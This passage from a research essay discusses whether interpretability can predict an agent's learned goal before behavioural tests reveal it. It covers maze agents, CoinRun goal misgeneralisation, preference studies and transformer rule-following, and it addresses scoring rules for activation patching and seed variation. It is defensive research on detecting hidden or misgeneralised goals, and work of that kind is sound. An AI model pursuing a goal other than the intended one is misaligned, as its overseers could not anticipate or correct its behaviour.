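The rule for patching should be agreed in advance. Replacing the activations at the flag's entry with those from another maze effectively moves the flag inside the model, which is much the same as running the test meant to reveal its goal. Analysts who may patch should therefore be scored separately from those who may only read weights and activations on ordinary training mazes. The predictions should also cover individual mazes, because a model might follow whichever cell is nearer, much as the cheese-seeking network did.

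No published study seems to have done all of this. Brown and Young come closest in testing behaviour. They trained convolutional agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and trained some of them on a second goal in a later stage. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Values learned in the first stage often persisted after the second.

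Brown and Young predict these preferences from the training history alone, by simulating how the value of each colour and shape would change as training rewards it. This sets a demanding baseline, because an analyst with access to the network's internals ought to do better than someone who knows only how the model was trained. The clearest way to show an advantage would be to train many models identically except for the random seed. If they ended up following different cues, an analyst could not use the training history to predict which model followed which cue, but might be able to use the internals. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed, so their results do not show how often models that differ only in seed follow different cues.

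*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CoinRun agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin. Anyone who had found this before moving the coin could have predicted that the agent would ignore it, but researchers already knew that such agents did so when the paper came out. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

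*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made predictions of this kind for transformers that classify strings of brackets or turn English statements into questions. Across many models, certain attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar data. Some of these patterns predicted a rule even though causal tests suggested that they suppressed it. An analyst could therefore correctly predict which cue a maze transformer follows without having found the cause, and would still need to edit the model to find it.
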